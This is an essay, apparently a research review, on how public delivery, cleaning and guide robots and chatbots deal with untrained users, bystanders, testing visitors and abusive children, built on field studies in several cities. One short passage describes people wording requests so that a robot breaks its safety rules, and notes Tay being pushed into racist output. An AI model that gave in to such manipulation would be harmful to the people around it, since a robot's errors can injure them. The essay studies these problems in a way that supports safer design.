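# How robots and conversational AI in public places should treat untrained users, curious children and abusive people

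## Who a public robot or chatbot meets, and what it can do

Robots now carry groceries along pavements, mop airport floors and answer visitors' questions in museums and churches. Chatbots also answer questions, by text or voice. Both are agents, meaning systems that act or speak without a person choosing each step. Most newer agents that talk use a large language model (LLM), an AI model that generates their speech and sometimes their plans. Most of the people they meet have had no training in using them, and many did not choose to meet them. How the agents should treat these people is a question for human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of how people and robots behave towards each other, and for the companies and cities that deploy them.

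Outside a Co-op shop in England, some young children stood in the way of a few delivery robots to look at them. The robots were knee-high boxes on six wheels, weighing about 35 kilograms each. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti filmed the scene and, in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (2024), describe the children as excited, so they were probably playing. But a child who blocks a robot may also be confused about whether it is about to move. An adult may be protesting, like the retired professor whose arrest Wilkins reported in *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (2026). Someone who repeatedly steps in front of the robot may enjoy tormenting it. All of this is obstruction, which means blocking an agent's path or task for any reason. Robot abuse is a narrower term for repeated obstruction, insults or violence directed at a robot. *Beyond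 the Uncanny Valley* (2025) defines abuse as behavior that resembles aggression between humans, including everything from verbal harassment to deliberate destruction.

### How a public place differs from a study or a workplace

People in a laboratory study have usually answered a poster or an email, read an information sheet and agreed in advance to interact with a robot. Often the researchers have also given them some training. In a place that anyone may enter, people meet the robot without any of this preparation. Blair, Gregory and Foster (2025) drew this contrast in *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment*, after placing a talking robot head in a large British church for three days. A workplace is closer to the laboratory, since the same colleagues meet the same machine every day and learn how it behaves.

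Most people near a public robot are not using it. Human-robot interaction researchers call them "incidentally copresent persons", a term that Dobrosovestnova (2025) takes from earlier work in *Inconsequential Encounters*, a thesis on delivery robots in Tallinn. A plainer word is bystander, meaning a person who shares a space with an agent without having chosen to use it. In the field trials that *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) describes, most passers-by walked past the robot without noticing it. An untrained user uses the agent but knows little about how it works. A witness is a third party who sees someone mistreat an agent. One person can be all three within a minute.

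Encounters are also short and rarely repeat, so a robot or chatbot usually has no history with the person and little time to build one. In *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public*, Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026) pool 42 years of experience with such deployments. They describe very brief, one-off meetings at sites largely outside the researcher's control, and they warn other researchers to be ready for antagonism.

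A public robot also meets people in groups. In the church, strangers gathered to watch whoever was talking to the robot and got in the way of other visitors. *Playing the robot's advocate* (2025) reports that onlookers in a museum kept commenting on what the robot was doing, often calling it "it" or "he" in its presence. A microphone in front of such a group picks up remarks both about the robot and to it, and software has to tell them apart.

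Staff may be far away. *Sharing the Sidewalk* (Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues, 2023) covers six months of a delivery robot trial in Pittsburgh. At first an employee walked near the robots, but later only a remote operator (a person who monitors an agent from a distance and can take over) watched them. The public does not always know that such operators exist. Several passers-by whom Dobrosovestnova interviewed did not know that anyone could step in, which matters if a robot is stuck or doing something alarming.

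### What the person wants

Dobrosovestnova sorts people by their relation to the robot: customers, the "up-keepers" who maintain and supervise it, commuters on foot or on wheels, and those who take an active stance as Helper, Bully or Explorer. That scheme suits a study of how a robot fits into a city, but sorting encounters by what the person wants is more useful for deciding how an agent should respond.

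People who meet a robot in public most often want to get past it. Pelikan and colleagues found that when people react to delivery robots at all, the reaction is usually fleeting, such as a sidestep or a slight change of course. They call these small adjustments accommodation work, and argue that robots get through a street because people there do this work for them. Passers-by may also help a robot, as one did in their recordings by interrupting a walk to press the button at a pedestrian crossing where a robot was waiting.

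Other people want to use the agent but make mistakes that can look like mischief. Visitors to the church mistook the robot's separate microphone for a button and tapped it or picked it up, which ruined the sound the robot needed to understand them.

A third aim people have is to see how the machine reacts. For *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces*, Bu, Fischer and Ju (2025) sent two rolling rubbish bins around a plaza in Manhattan and logged 274 interactions. People waved, whistled and held out litter, and some covered a bin's camera to see what it would do.

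Some people want to stop the machine on principle. They may block its path, but their objections are often less visible. Weinberg and colleagues describe an older couple in Aachen who told researchers that a delivery robot should not be allowed on the street. One visitor to the church happily talked to ChatGPT on a phone but refused to be seen using AI in public.

Other people want to hurt or humiliate. Abuse of talking agents is mostly verbal, and it was common well before current chatbots. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018) cites studies in which abuse made up between 10% and over 40% of what people said to artificial agents.

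The last aim is to make the agent break its rules. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, describe a range of intent. At the mild end, a user who means no harm makes a slightly unsafe request to see whether the robot will comply. At the other end, an attacker words instructions to cause targeted damage. In between, ordinary users accidentally trigger unsafe behaviour that no designer foresaw. A robot that follows free-form speech is exposed to all of them, and its errors can injure people. An older example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was built to learn from its conversations. Within 16 hours of its release, it was producing racist and sexist abuse because people had sent it so much.

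A person can shift between these aims from one moment to the next. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent two weeks walking beside delivery robots in Seoul. Office workers heading out to lunch grumbled that the robot was in the way, but those coming back tended to find it endearing, and some patted it.

### Conduct is visible, motive is not

An agent can sense what someone does, but it has to infer why, which is hard. In one of the Manhattan recordings, a man follows a robotic bin, swears, and asks one pedestrian after another who is behind it. When somebody replies that they love the robots, he pulls the bin over and walks off. Judged by his actions alone, this was an assault. Bu and colleagues think he probably took the robots for public surveillance, which would make it closer to protest, but they base this on his questions and on privacy worries that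 other people raised in interviews. They say the footage did not show why people liked or disliked the robots.

Those researchers could replay the scene as often as they wished, but a robot on the spot has a few seconds and a worse view. It will sometimes mistake a confused person for an abuser, or the reverse. The first mistake insults or frightens someone who did nothing wrong, and the second may leave a person nearby at risk. It seems sensible for the robot to start with a response that would be acceptable under any of the likely motives, and to go further only if the conduct justifies it, for instance because it continues after a clear request or because someone is about to get hurt. When a child is in front of a delivery robot, the robot should first stop, because that is right whether the child is playing, puzzled or spiteful.

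### What the agent can do

In rough order of force, an agent can carry on, yield, explain, ask, refuse, end the exchange, leave, or call a person.

Carrying on with the task suits most encounters. A chatbot can ignore an insult and answer the question that came with it. A 35-kilogram robot can't carry on when somebody is standing in front of it. Starship, the company that runs the robots in the English study, states that they come to a complete halt in that case, and that on narrow pavements they reverse and move out of the way. Moving out of the way is yielding, or giving way to another party who wants the same space, but a halt alone is not. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed an airport cleaning robot that stopped in front of two pairs of travellers, waited while they hesitated, and set off again just as they began to walk round it. A mother had to tug her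 child along to get clear. The travellers could not tell whether the robot was letting them through or had merely stopped.

Explaining means telling people what the machine is doing and why, by voice, screen or sign. It is a mild measure, but it has side effects. When the church team put up a large information board about their study, some visitors kept others from reaching the robot while they read the board, then left.

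A robot that asks people to let it pass shifts the effort onto them. Delivery robots in Seoul sounded a horn or played a recorded voice: "Hello, I'm delivering. Let me pass by." The message was polite, but Cheon and Shin observed that people consistently gave way and the robots rarely did. The robots sounded the horn only for people in their path, never for a box, a banner or a dog.

Refusing means declining a request or telling someone to stop. Words alone may achieve little. *Too good to be true* (2024) reports a trial in which people stole cookies from a small humanoid robot and pressed its power button. When the robot objected aloud, two people walked off quickly, but most of the others were amused and touched it more, until the experimenters came over. Ending the conversation can also provoke people. When the church robot did this with a group who kept going off topic, one of them responded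 with a sexist insult.

A machine needs wheels and a clear path to leave, so a kiosk cannot do it. A heavy robot pulling away from a crowd of children may also be more dangerous than one that stays put. Calling a remote operator, a member of staff or, in the worst case, the police comes last because it takes up people's time and can bring in someone with authority over the user. In the airport, a cleaning supervisor had to drive a robot out of a stream of passengers leaving a plane.

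The responses are ordered by force, not by preference. If the agent meets a lost child or an injured traveller, it should call a person first. The agent can also carry out any of these responses well or badly. A safe refusal means declining, stopping or leaving without harming anyone, while still giving the person a way to get help. A station chatbot may reasonably stop talking to a man who is swearing at it, but if he has missed the last train it should still show him where the help desk is.

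### Whose interests count

The person in the encounter has an interest in safety, respectful treatment and getting where they were going. Other people nearby want a clear pavement, an undisturbed queue or, in the church, quiet. Staff have to right the toppled machine or calm the angry customer. The operator, meaning the organisation that runs the agent, wants to complete the delivery, keep the hardware intact and avoid scandal.

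These interests can conflict in ordinary situations. Weinberg and colleagues recount that when pedestrians in Tallinn dug delivery robots out of the snow, some social media commenters objected that the public was giving a company free labour. Some people also ask whether the agent has interests of its own, and *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* notes that attacks on robots raise questions about what deserves ethical consideration.

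### Kinds of evidence

In a laboratory study, researchers control the setting and can change one feature of the robot while leaving the rest alone. But the participants are volunteers who know they are being observed, so they have little reason to be rude, hurried or hostile. Online experiments have the further drawback that participants judge a film or a written story instead of encountering the robot in person.

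A field study observes people who meet the agent in ordinary life. Their behaviour is real, but so many things vary at once that its causes are hard to identify. Field studies can also take place under unusual conditions. In Pittsburgh, only nine deliveries were for residents, while about 1,400 were simulated. Many routes used wider or quieter pavements, and the robots did not go out in heavy rain and snow.

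In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person controls a robot that seems autonomous. Two researchers steered the robotic bins in Manhattan with joysticks, following instructions to keep the bins' behaviour socially appropriate. In Delft, another team had a delivery robot ignore people and found that this was likely to cause conflict. Such studies can test behaviour that no machine can yet manage by itself, but the operator supplies judgement that the real product may lack.

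Interviews can reveal motives that cameras miss, but only for people willing to stop, and only as those people explain themselves afterwards. *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* uses clips that members of the public posted online, which over-represent whatever seemed worth filming. Reeves, in *Understanding Robot Autonomy in Public*, similarly criticises earlier research for favouring rescues in the snow and vandalism over everyday encounters. Incident records are even more biased in this way, since nobody files a report when nothing happens. Conversation logs record exactly what people typed or said to a talking agent, but seldom who they were or what was happening around them.

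Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can show what follows if a machine always gives way, but only for the aims and pay-offs the modeller assumed. Law determines what an operator may do, but not whether it will work. Research ethics was developed for participants who can consent beforehand, and it is hard to apply where hundreds of people walk past the camera and asking each of them is impractical, as Brown and colleagues found at the airport.

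## Field observation of passers-by and untrained users

Researchers who watch robots working in public record some abuse, but they far more often record ordinary behaviour that the robots cannot handle. People speak while the robot is speaking, hold a phone in front of its camera, or make room for it and then find that it has stopped.

### A talking head in a church

The robot Blair and colleagues placed in the church was a Furhat, a table-top head with a face projected onto a mask. It surveyed visitors on their way out and answered questions about the building's history in six languages. The first author walked around the church for the three days and took field notes instead of filming. From these notes, the researchers identified ten types of "atypical" user, but they gave no count of how often each appeared.

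Several types interfered with the robot's sensing. The "phubber", a word for someone who ignores company in favour of a phone, talked to the robot only while filming it. The raised phone could hide almost the whole face from the robot's camera, including the eyes, which a medical mask leaves visible. "Button pushers" added noise when they handled the microphone, which was an array of small microphones. Software delays each microphone's signal slightly and adds the signals together, so that speech from one direction stands out from the background. The calculation relies on the array staying in place, so moving it could also make speech harder to pick out.

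"Robot touchers", both children and adults, put their hands on the robot's face and head. The motors that hold the head in position push back against a hand and can break. The first author stepped in only once, when someone tried to roll the head. Crowds caused trouble just by watching, because they added voices and faces while the robot was talking with one person.

Other types of user disrupted the turn-taking. The robot treated closeness and a steady gaze as signs that someone wanted to talk, and it spoke first. "Starers" came up, looked, said nothing and eventually left. "Readers" stood where a speaker would stand to read the study's sign. "Abusers" talked off topic and ended with an insult.

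The remaining visitors wanted nothing from the robot. "Disinterested" ones leaned on the microphone's plinth to photograph the church, and some entered the cordoned area that held the power cables. On camera, they would look much like people about to speak. "Preoccupied" visitors did not notice the small robot. One of the "conscientious objectors" hoped the robot would not start talking, for fear of disturbing the quiet and being looked at. A robot that greets everyone within range would put this visitor in that situation.

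One observer in one building can show that such behaviour occurs, but not how common it is. Still, nine of the ten types involve no hostility. A robot that treated silence, touch or a covered camera as misuse would have misjudged most of these visitors.

### A robot guide in an Osaka mall

*What Drives You to Interact?* (Koike, Okafuji and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts that the church study lacks. The researchers put Sota, a humanoid robot 27 centimetres tall, next to the map on the ground floor of a large shopping mall in Osaka. It ran for two days, eight hours a day, with no hidden operator. The language model GPT-4o wrote its answers using a database of information about the mall. A 13-inch screen showed the words the software had recognised, what the robot was doing and an animated route to the shop. An experimenter stood a little way off.

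The researchers recorded 17 hours of video and identified every time visitors stopped to look at the robot. These 232 interactions lasted from six seconds to five minutes and involved 565 people, 126 of whom appeared to be preschool children. Somebody started a conversation in 163 interactions, and 110 of these conversations, about two-thirds, included at least one failure. Overlapping speech or bad timing occurred 81 times and system errors 52 times. The robot gave wrong directions 18 times, and 11 times it misheard someone or answered a remark not meant for it.

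The robot's turn-taking helps to explain the overlaps. Its software used the camera image to estimate how far away each visitor was. When the robot detected someone, it turned its head and played a stock greeting that invited questions, but it switched on speech recognition only when the person came close. Visitors who spoke before then, or while the robot was still talking, could go unheard. One man asked for McDonald's three times, each time while the robot was speaking, and gave up. A woman looking for the bus stop had the same trouble, but she paused, leaned forward, asked again and got directions.

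The only error the robot could detect was a failure to produce its own speech, in which case it apologised and asked the person to try again. Visitors had to repair any other problem themselves. Going by Koike and colleagues' percentages, about 55 of the 110 troubled conversations never became a meaningful exchange. In another 44, visitors got the conversation working again, usually by waiting for the robot to finish or by repeating themselves. In the remaining 11, several people, often including children, started and interrupted exchanges with the robot.

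A robot could mistake these rescues for hostility, because people who are not getting through come closer, speak up and repeat themselves. Software that treated a raised voice and a nearby face as aggression would penalise them for coping with the machine's fault.

### People who test the robot

Koike and colleagues also sorted the groups by their apparent motive for approaching. Some groups had more than one, so the counts below overlap.

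| Motive | Groups | What they typically did | Most common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 65 | Asked for directions and looked more at the screen than at the robot | No failure (25 groups) |
| Experiment | 73 | Asked for places they did not need, then tried harder questions | A failure that they repaired (23) |
| Curiosity | 85 | Watched the robot, or paid it compliments and asked its name | No conversation (51) |
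| Education | 28 | Encouraged a child to greet the robot | No conversation (12) |

People experimenting with the robot asked for directions because the screen told them to, then often walked off the other way or interrupted the robot mid-answer. One asked, "Where is my boss?" Earlier field research that Koike and colleagues cite describes people waving in front of a robot's face and grimacing at it to see what it would do. Software trained on cooperative users would classify all of this as suspicious, because the questions are odd and the users interrupt and don't act on the answers.

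The visitors who experimented with the robot were often the friendliest, speaking to it as they would to a close friend even when it failed. One cheerfully said, "Hey, listen to me!" Only a few users were abusive. One called the robot "ball head", another told it to go to hell, and a third raised a middle finger when it could not respond. These users came from the experimenting and curious groups, so testing and abuse can overlap. But even if ten of the 73 experimenting groups had been abusive, which is probably too many, a robot that treated every odd question as an attack would have been wrong about the other 63.

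Odd input is therefore weak evidence of hostility. A guide robot that hears a silly question can give a light answer or say that it doesn't know, and keep firmer responses for insults, threats and rough handling. Koike and colleagues suggest that experimenters improvise replies, which language models may also be good at, but they did not compare improvising with any other policy. A robot that can move or lift things should still decline to do anything harmful, even if the person is joking.

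The researchers inferred visitors' motives from the video and did not interview them. Two of the researchers compared their coding of a tenth of the data and reached a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is respectable for people who could replay each clip. But they concede that function-minded visitors and experimenters are hard to tell apart as they approach, when a robot has to decide how to treat them. Another robot elsewhere could also meet a different mix of visitors, because Sota looks like a toy, shoppers may have time to play, and Japanese norms favour restraint in public.

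*Human Group Presence, Group Characteristics, and Group Norms Affect Human-Robot Interaction* reports on 2,714 people who got directions from a humanoid robot in a Japanese mall. People in groups followed their group's norm for dealing with the robot more than individuals did. In Osaka, adults in the education-minded families would say "hello" for a child to copy, and the robot could not always tell whether they were speaking to the child or to it.

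### Walking past a moving robot

A moving robot affects people who never speak to it. Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2022) studied how pedestrians at a train station reacted to a large commercial cleaning robot (*Findings From A Qualitative Field Study with An Autonomous Robot in Public*). Most noticed the robot, about a third ignored it, and one in four evaded it by changing their pace or path.

A later observation in Ulm, Germany, produced a higher figure. In August 2023, researchers filmed two cleaning robots in an underground passage over two days and analysed about two hours of the video. Of 498 pedestrians, 91% looked at the robot and 55% changed their path. Nearly all who changed path began to turn more than 1.2 metres away from the robot. The passage had more room for a detour than the station, and the researchers counted even slight turns by people whom other observers might have classed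 as ignoring the robot.

The Ulm team had expected people on their phones to react later. About 29% of phone users never looked at the robot, compared with 8% of everyone else, but the study found no statistically significant difference in how often the two groups changed their path or how close they were to the robot when they did. Only 38 people were on their phones, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. It also left out anyone who took a side exit, some of whom may have done so to avoid the robot.

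Pelikan and colleagues studied how people and robots sort out who goes where, which counting detours does little to explain. They shot about 12 hours of video over three days in Milton Keynes and Northampton, sometimes ordering a delivery themselves and following the robot from the shop. They also spent a week observing in Tallinn.

One ten-second sequence shows accommodation work in detail. A restaurant worker is about to put a traffic cone in front of an open basement door when a delivery robot approaches. He looks at it and pulls his trolley back. The robot stops, then turns right, and he shifts position while watching it. When it rolls forward, he pulls the trolley in further. It swings left and then right again, towards the trolley, so he draws in the front end too. He goes back to the cones only when the robot has room to pass, glancing round to check that it clears the trolley. He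 has had to notice the robot, guess its route, correct his guess twice and interrupt his job to make space, which left the open basement door without its cone for a few seconds longer.

Two people would share this effort more evenly, because someone who is let through usually hurries a little, but the robots did not. In Northampton or Milton Keynes, a window cleaner stopped work and stood aside for a robot, which then seemed to slow down. He said "Come on, then" and "hurry up", and gave it a small kick. Pelikan and colleagues read this as a push to get the robot moving, but it would look like abuse in bump sensor data or in a clip that began with the kick.

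Pedestrians made quicker adjustments. Two people walking side by side fell into single file and squeezed past a lamp post. Another turned sideways and lifted a bag to fit between the post and the robot. Someone walking behind a robot nearly tripped over it when it braked hard at some markings on the ground, with nothing visible in its way.

That near-fall complicates the case for stopping as the safe default. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes a waist-high robot that searches a Munich park for cigarette butts and bottle caps, and treats stopping before contact as the simplest form of interactivity. Stopping protects the person in front of the robot, but anyone behind it needs warning, so the robot should slow gradually before it halts unless there is an emergency.

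### When the robot cannot read the scene

Brown and colleagues recorded six hours of video of two airport cleaning robots, one chest-high and one hip-high. They chose 40 clips for close study because something in them went wrong, went notably well or seemed especially typical. The clips show why robots need to do more than avoid collisions, but because of how they were chosen, they can't be used to estimate how often problems occur.

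At a café, a robot headed for the gap between the first and second people in a queue. The man in front stepped forward and the two women behind him moved back. The robot stopped and wiggled. After a second or two, the second person widened the gap further, but the robot turned away and went round the far side, where the third person had to move as well. Everyone in the queue had made room, mostly on a route the robot never took. A person would have recognised the queue at a glance and seen that the gap led only to a counter.

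A robot cleaned back and forth about a metre from the doors of a busy toilet, where people were waiting for companions with bags at their feet. It steered between one couple and their luggage, and they had to snatch the bags out of its way. Then it stopped in front of the door. Other travellers could easily see that the bags belonged to the couple, but the robot didn't adjust its path accordingly.

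Brown and colleagues argue that the frustrations these robots cause add up across many passengers, and that awkward movements which are a nuisance today could block a concourse if robots became common. They are replying to the argument that the robots are good enough, since they mostly avoided collisions, the delays were short, the airport regarded them as a success, and public spaces cope with small disruptions all the time. The claim about accumulated frustration fits their recordings. The claim about blocked concourses is a forecast, but a reasonable one, because a queue that can make room for one robot may not be able to make room for five.

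### Who does the accommodating

A commuter may step aside for a robot once a day, while somebody who works on its route has to do so repeatedly. In Seoul, a woman handing out flyers near a crossing waved a robot on, saying "Move along quickly." Cheon and Shin also spoke to street cleaners, couriers and people collecting recyclables, and found that those who spent much of their time on the road were not bothered by the robots. Some restaurant staff even preferred them to delivery drivers, because they were tired of dealing with people all day. Cheon and Shin call their findings partial, but they suggest that making room for robots doesn't always breed resentment. A lack of resentment doesn't show approval, though, since people can make room for a robot without accepting it, as Pelikan and colleagues point out.

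At the airport, the robots saved the cleaners time, but looking after them became part of the cleaners' job. The cleaners drove the robots to each area, took over when a robot got too close to people, and sometimes re-cleaned a floor that a robot had just mopped.

Robots that get stuck need more from passers-by. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* describes a study in which a hidden operator deliberately stopped a robot at ambiguous obstacles in three places over nine days. The robot had a peephole, meant to draw people in through curiosity because a direct request might disturb them. This is a gentler way to recruit help, but the team changed the design during the study, so the peephole's own effect is hard to isolate.

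People with disabilities may bear more of the burden of adjusting to robots, but there is little field evidence on this. All these adjustments depend on noticing the robot, guessing where it will go and moving quickly. A wheelchair user cannot turn sideways at a lamp post, and a blind pedestrian cannot see that the machine has stopped. Cheon and Shin note that the delivery trial in Pittsburgh revealed accessibility problems, and that tactile paving, the textured slabs that guide blind people, affected the robots they followed in Seoul. A robot may therefore falter where a blind person is walking. Pelikan and colleagues, and Brown and colleagues, analyse only encounters in which people managed to get out of the way.

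*Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) uses workshops with people with mobility disabilities and robotics practitioners rather than field observation. Such workshops can reveal needs that designers overlook, but not how often a robot blocks someone's way. Until there is better evidence, a robot should not rely on people being able to move out of its way. If it can't get by, it should back off and leave a usable path.

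### Design advice and how far anyone has tested it

The evidence is strongest for predictable motion. In Ulm, researchers ran a larger and a smaller robot, each moving in two patterns, circles and offset rectangles. About 48% of pedestrians changed their path when the robot moved in circles, compared with 61% when it moved in rectangles. The larger robot caused more detours than the smaller one, 64% compared with 48%. The researchers recommend small robots and circular patterns.

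The comparison doesn't show why people responded differently to the two robots. The rectangular pattern took up more space and involved more tight turns, so people may have been avoiding a robot that was in their way rather than one they found hard to predict. The robots also sounded different and had different visible parts. When a second person coded some of the video, the two coders agreed only modestly on who had changed path, with a kappa of 0.29. The result is a reason to prefer a small robot that keeps to a compact route, but it is only weak evidence about predictability.

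*Experiences Developing Socially Acceptable Interactions for a Robotic Trash Barrel* (Yang, 2015) starts from the observation that people read social meaning into the movements of robots that look nothing like a person. Brown and colleagues build on the same idea when they suggest that a robot waiting for a lift should stand where people can tell it is waiting. They also propose that robots recognise queues, groups and staff. They drew these proposals from their video and did not test them.

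A visible state means showing people what the machine has heard and what it is doing. The Osaka robot's screen displayed the words it had recognised and a message that it was thinking. Checking the screen was one way visitors recovered from a failure. But Koike and colleagues never ran the robot without the screen, so its benefit is unknown, and the 81 overlaps happened with it in place. Blair and colleagues propose a similar tablet for the church robot, which would support the conversation without replacing it and perhaps also show how confident the software is that it heard correctly. A screen is no use to someone who cannot see it, so the same information should also be available as sound.

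Stating the robot's purpose is also untested. Blair and colleagues concluded that their own information board was too complex, and suggest a light-hearted sign instead. Location can partly substitute for a stated purpose. In Osaka, people who wanted directions often came over from the mall map, so a robot in that spot can reasonably start by assuming that a visitor is looking for a shop.

Blair and colleagues recommend gluing and labelling parts that people mistake for controls. They point out that offices already label coffee machines and entry gates for the same reason. Glue would keep the microphone array in position, which is enough for direction-finding, but people could still tap it. A label might stop them if they read it. Hiding the microphone might work better, though moving it further from the person speaking would make the speech harder to pick out.

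The airport cleaners' simpler remedy was to run the robots at night where possible, when the gates are less busy. The Ulm researchers also recommend quiet hours. This works well for floor-cleaning robots, but delivery robots have to go out at busy times such as lunch.

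## Field studies of children who obstruct and hit robots

Children in an Osaka shopping complex blocked, insulted and kicked a robot called Robovie 2, about a decade before the smaller guide robot Sota answered questions in a mall in the same city. In the first of three studies, researchers programmed Robovie 2 to get away from the children. In the second, they asked the children why they had done it, and in the third, they traced how a child goes from looking at a robot to punching it. The roboticist Takayuki Kanda co-authored all three studies, so they are not independent lines of research.

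### What the children did

Dražen Brščić, Kanda and colleagues had a remotely controlled Robovie 2 patrol the complex. When somebody obstructed the robot, it politely asked them to step aside. If they didn't move, it went in the opposite direction. Kate Darling, who studies robot ethics, describes their work in IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*.

Some children deliberately stood in the robot's way, particularly when they were in groups without an adult. Obstruction was the most common problem, but it often escalated. One child called the robot an "idiot" eight times, and a couple of times a child hit its head with a bottle. Improbable Research's *Little Kids versus (slightly bigger) Robots* (2015) quotes a fuller list of the abuse from the team that interviewed the children, including kicking, punching and beating the robot, folding its arms,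 and bending the joints of its arms and head.

Asking the children to move achieved little, and different wording probably would not have helped. Reviewing the mall work in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*, Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024) conclude that neither polite nor strong nor emotional words seem to work well. One likely reason is that children found the request entertaining. Stepping in front of the robot made it talk, and staying there made it turn round. Both reactions would satisfy a child who wanted to see what the robot would do, and the child could get them again a minute later.

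Adults may react the same way. The robot whose cookies people stole also asked them to stop, and *Too good to be true* suggests that such a request can encourage abusers who find it funny. In the mall, nobody compared the talking robot with a silent one, so this explanation remains a guess. If it is right, repeating the request every few seconds makes the game more fun.

### Predicting abuse and getting away

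Since speaking to the children had not stopped the abuse, Brščić and colleagues tried to help the robot avoid it. They found that children abused the robot mainly when they were in groups with no adults nearby. Their statistical model estimates the probability of abuse from how long an interaction has lasted, how many pedestrians are around, and whether the people present are taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. It uses height as a proxy for age, which a robot's sensors cannot measure directly.

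If two people about 1.2 metres tall have stood next to the robot for a minute in an empty corridor, they are probably children on their own, so the estimated risk is high. If someone 1.7 metres tall is standing with them, that person is probably a parent, and the risk is lower.

The robot needs more than an estimate of its current risk to decide where to go, so the researchers combined the model with a simulator of pedestrian behaviour. This allowed the robot to anticipate an abusive situation and leave before it developed. When the risk is too high, the robot changes course towards a taller person or a more crowded area, where an adult could step in.

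Brščić and colleagues then tried the system in a real mall, and it reduced the abuse. This is better evidence than observation alone, because the researchers changed the robot's behaviour and saw a difference in the place where the problem arose. The trial does not show which part of the escape rule helped, because the robot moved away from children and towards adults at the same time, and either change might have been enough.

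Nishiwaki and colleagues, who include Brščić, acknowledge that escaping also interrupted the robot's task, so it did not solve the disruption. A fair test of an escape rule would count finished patrols or deliveries as well as attacks, because a robot that spent all day beside the security desk would suffer very little abuse but do no useful work. How much an escape disrupts the work also depends on the job. A guide robot loses little by moving to a busier spot, because its users are there, but a delivery robot has to reach an address. A cleaning robot that heads for a crowd would cause the same trouble as the ones at the airport.

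The 1.4-metre threshold is also an unreliable way to tell children from adults. Most wheelchair users sit lower than that and some standing adults are shorter, while many eleven-year-olds are taller. A robot that relied on height could move away from a disabled customer who wanted directions and treat a group of tall children as supervising adults. Requiring some bad conduct as well, such as two deliberate blocks in a row, would reduce the first mistake. But the rule is meant to make the robot leave early, and this requirement would delay it.

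Escaping towards an adult also means that a shopper is expected to discipline other people's children, which is much more demanding accommodation work than stepping aside. The mall trial relied on adults to discourage abuse, whether or not they wanted to.

### What the children said about it

Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues, again including Kanda, asked children why they had abused the robot, whether it seemed human-like and whether it suffered. Over 13 days they obtained usable interviews with 23 children aged five to nine, all of whom had seriously abused the robot, including by physical contact.

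Most of the children said they were curious about the robot's reactions or enjoyed abusing it. Nishiwaki and colleagues list peer pressure as another common reason for the abuse. According to IEEE Spectrum, 74% of the 23 children described the robot as human-like and 13% as machine-like. Half believed they were causing it stress or pain.

Since 17 children thought the robot was human-like and only about 12 thought it was suffering, at least about five must have found it human-like without thinking it was suffering. A five-year-old may call a robot human-like because it talks and has arms, without believing that it has feelings.

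The sample of 23 children is small, and even if it had been random, the true share of such children who saw the robot as human-like could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 90%. Children who have just hit a robot may also want to give the adult questioning them an acceptable answer, and "I wanted to see what it would do" sounds better than "my friends were watching". Peer pressure could therefore matter more than the interviews suggest.

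### Whether a more lifelike robot would be safer

Designers might hope that people will spare a robot that seems alive. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* sets out the reasoning that the better a robot imitates human looks, personality or behaviour, the stronger the emotional and protective responses it should arouse when someone abuses it. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* offers some support, citing research in which people felt most empathy for very human-looking robots and steadily less for more mechanical ones. Darling recalls an informal demonstration by the radio programme Radiolab, in which children held a Barbie doll, a hamster and a Furby (a talking furry toy) upside down. They held the doll for a long time but quickly let go of the hamster. They knew the Furby was a toy, but it protested loudly and they worried about hurting it.

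Seeing a robot as human-like is not enough to stop a child from hitting it, since about three-quarters of the abusive children Nomura and colleagues interviewed saw the robot that way and hit it anyway. But the interviews can't show whether this perception encourages or discourages abuse, because they didn't include children who left the robot alone. If 95% of those children also saw the robot as human-like, the perception would be more common among peaceful children and might protect the robot. If only 50% did, it would be more common among abusers and might encourage abuse.

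The Furby result and the mall result could both be right. In the demonstration, adults had asked the children to hold the toy and were waiting to see what they did. In the mall, most of the trouble came from groups of children with no adult around. A cry of distress might move a child who is alone with an adult but amuse the same child among friends. The cry also gives a curious child the reaction they were looking for.

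Lifelike design may also affect witnesses more than abusers. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026) reports on an online study in which 201 adults, with an average age of about 44, each watched one of three 35-second clips of people mistreating a robot. The robots were a spider-like one with many legs, a two-legged one, and the Unitree G1, a humanoid. The spider's attacker tore off its legs one by one, while the other two robots were treated roughly in other ways, so any difference in viewers' reactions could come from the violence as well as the robot's shape. The study can show which robots adults feel sorry for, but not which ones a seven-year-old would refrain from kicking. Witnesses' sympathy also does little to protect robots in empty corridors, where abuse was most likely.

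Making a robot cry or plead looks like a poor defence against children, because about half of those interviewed already thought the robot was suffering and had carried on. Nishiwaki and colleagues report that earlier attempts to arouse pity did not work well either. They also cite an older, anecdotal account in which angry expressions somewhat calmed boys who were behaving aggressively towards a social robot, while other emotional expressions tended to make things worse. This was one reason they tested an angry robot on children in a laboratory.

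### From a first look to serious violence

In *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023) traced how nine children came to kick, punch or otherwise seriously abuse a robot, following each child from the first encounter until the child left. They used the Trajectory Equifinality Model, a qualitative method for charting the different routes by which people reach the same outcome. They identified four stages: approach, mild abuse, physical abuse and severe abuse. They also identified five "social guides", which are things other people do that help move a child into a stage.

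The nine children all became violent, so studying them alone cannot show how they differed from children who stopped earlier. Yamada and colleagues therefore looked for the same influences in two larger sets of data. For the first three influences, they coded the behaviour of all 522 children who visited the observed area in 12 hours of data. For the last two, they used 40 hours of data that included 363 children who had physically abused the robot, and examined whether these influences were associated with further escalation. That is about nine physically abusive children an hour, although those hours may not have been typical of the place.

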